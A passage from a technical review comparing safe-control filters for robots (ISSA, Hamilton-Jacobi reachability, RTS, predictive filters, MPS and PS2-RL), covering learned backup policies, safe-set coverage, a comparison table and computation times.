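The lateral error was 0.53 m, but no safe vehicle could average less than about 0.35 m because the target curve leaves the lane. Learning the backup policy roughly halved the error in both tasks by increasing the share of relevant states from which the system could recover. For the quadrotor, that share rose from 60% to 84%. The barrier layer is still needed after training. When Yun and colleagues removed it from a trained quadrotor policy, every episode broke the ceiling limit.

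A filter that simulates its backup policy correctly should have no violations, but MPS had some in the lane task. Yun and colleagues suspect chattering. The starting states may also have contributed, because they were chosen so that PS2-RL's backup policy could recover from them, and MPS's different recovery policy may not have been able to recover from them all.

In a separate test, the learned safe set covered 98.18% of the maximal invariant set from a reachability computation. This is strong evidence that a learned backup policy can make the safe set nearly as large as possible. But the test compared the sets at a single speed for a vehicle with three state variables, and its backup horizon was 3 seconds, compared with only 1 second for the vehicle in the table. Nobody can compute the maximal set for the quadrotor.

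### How these filters compare with ISSA

| Method | Model | Disturbances | Looks ahead | Work for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSA | Black box, plus limits on speed, acceleration and turning | Not covered | One step | One query, or about 90 for a correction |
| Hamilton-Jacobi filter | Equations | Worst case | Entire future, computed in advance | Reading V from a table |
| RTS | Equations | Tracking error | One plan | Comparing stored sets with obstacles |
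| Predictive filter | Usually equations | In robust versions | Several steps | Solving an optimization problem |
| MPS | Black box and backup policy | Not in the basic form | One step and the backup maneuver | One simulated maneuver |
| PS2-RL | Control-affine equations | Not covered | 1 to 2 seconds | Simulated maneuver, derivatives and a quadratic program |

ISSA needs to look only one step ahead because its safety index already accounts for later steps. Yang and colleagues draw a related distinction between functions that represent an invariant set, such as a safety index, and functions that combine all future constraints into one number, such as V. A backup-policy filter has neither kind of function in advance and instead runs a short simulation at every step.

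This simulation can require little computation. With steps of 0.05 seconds, MPS simulates nine steps per decision for the straight-line robot, one for the nominal action and eight for braking. ISSA needs fewer only when the nominal action is already safe. For a wheeled robot among stationary obstacles, MPS with full braking therefore needs little more than ISSA does. It also corrects actions faster, and it accepts more of the robot's safe states when the robot drives straight at an obstacle. MPS doesn't have to assume that only one obstacle is critical, because its simulation includes all of them.

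As with shields, ISSA has a practical, though unproven, advantage when a reliable braking controller is hard to find, as for a running four-legged robot. When obstacles move, a backup policy that stops the robot is not enough, since a cart can still hit it. Moving obstacles also cause problems for ISSA's proofs. In principle, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles them best, by treating the obstacle's motion as a worst-case disturbance, but this requires more state variables.

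Yun and colleagues argue that methods with explicit certificates, including safety indices, scale poorly and often make robots overcautious. The table of required gaps supports the criticism about overcaution. The criticism about scaling applies more to indices that a computer has to verify over the whole state space than to ISSA's hand-derived rule, which does not become harder to apply when the robot has more joints.

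No published study appears to compare ISSA experimentally with any of these filters. Yun and colleagues cite the journal paper on ISSA, but ISSA is not among the seven methods they tested against PS2-RL. The 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues compares ISSA, RTS and the framework of Fisac and colleagues, but only on their guarantees and assumptions.

The reported times do not settle the comparison either, because PS2-RL ran on a graphics processor with short equations of motion, while ISSA spent almost all its time in a general physics engine. PS2-RL needs 0.34 milliseconds per decision for its wheeled vehicle and 0.62 for the quadrotor, while ISSA's search takes 76 milliseconds for Point. Yun and colleagues propose a version of PS2-RL for differentiable simulators, which return derivatives along with the next state, but leave it to future work. Its barrier conditions would be approximate,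 so it would need extra safety margins.
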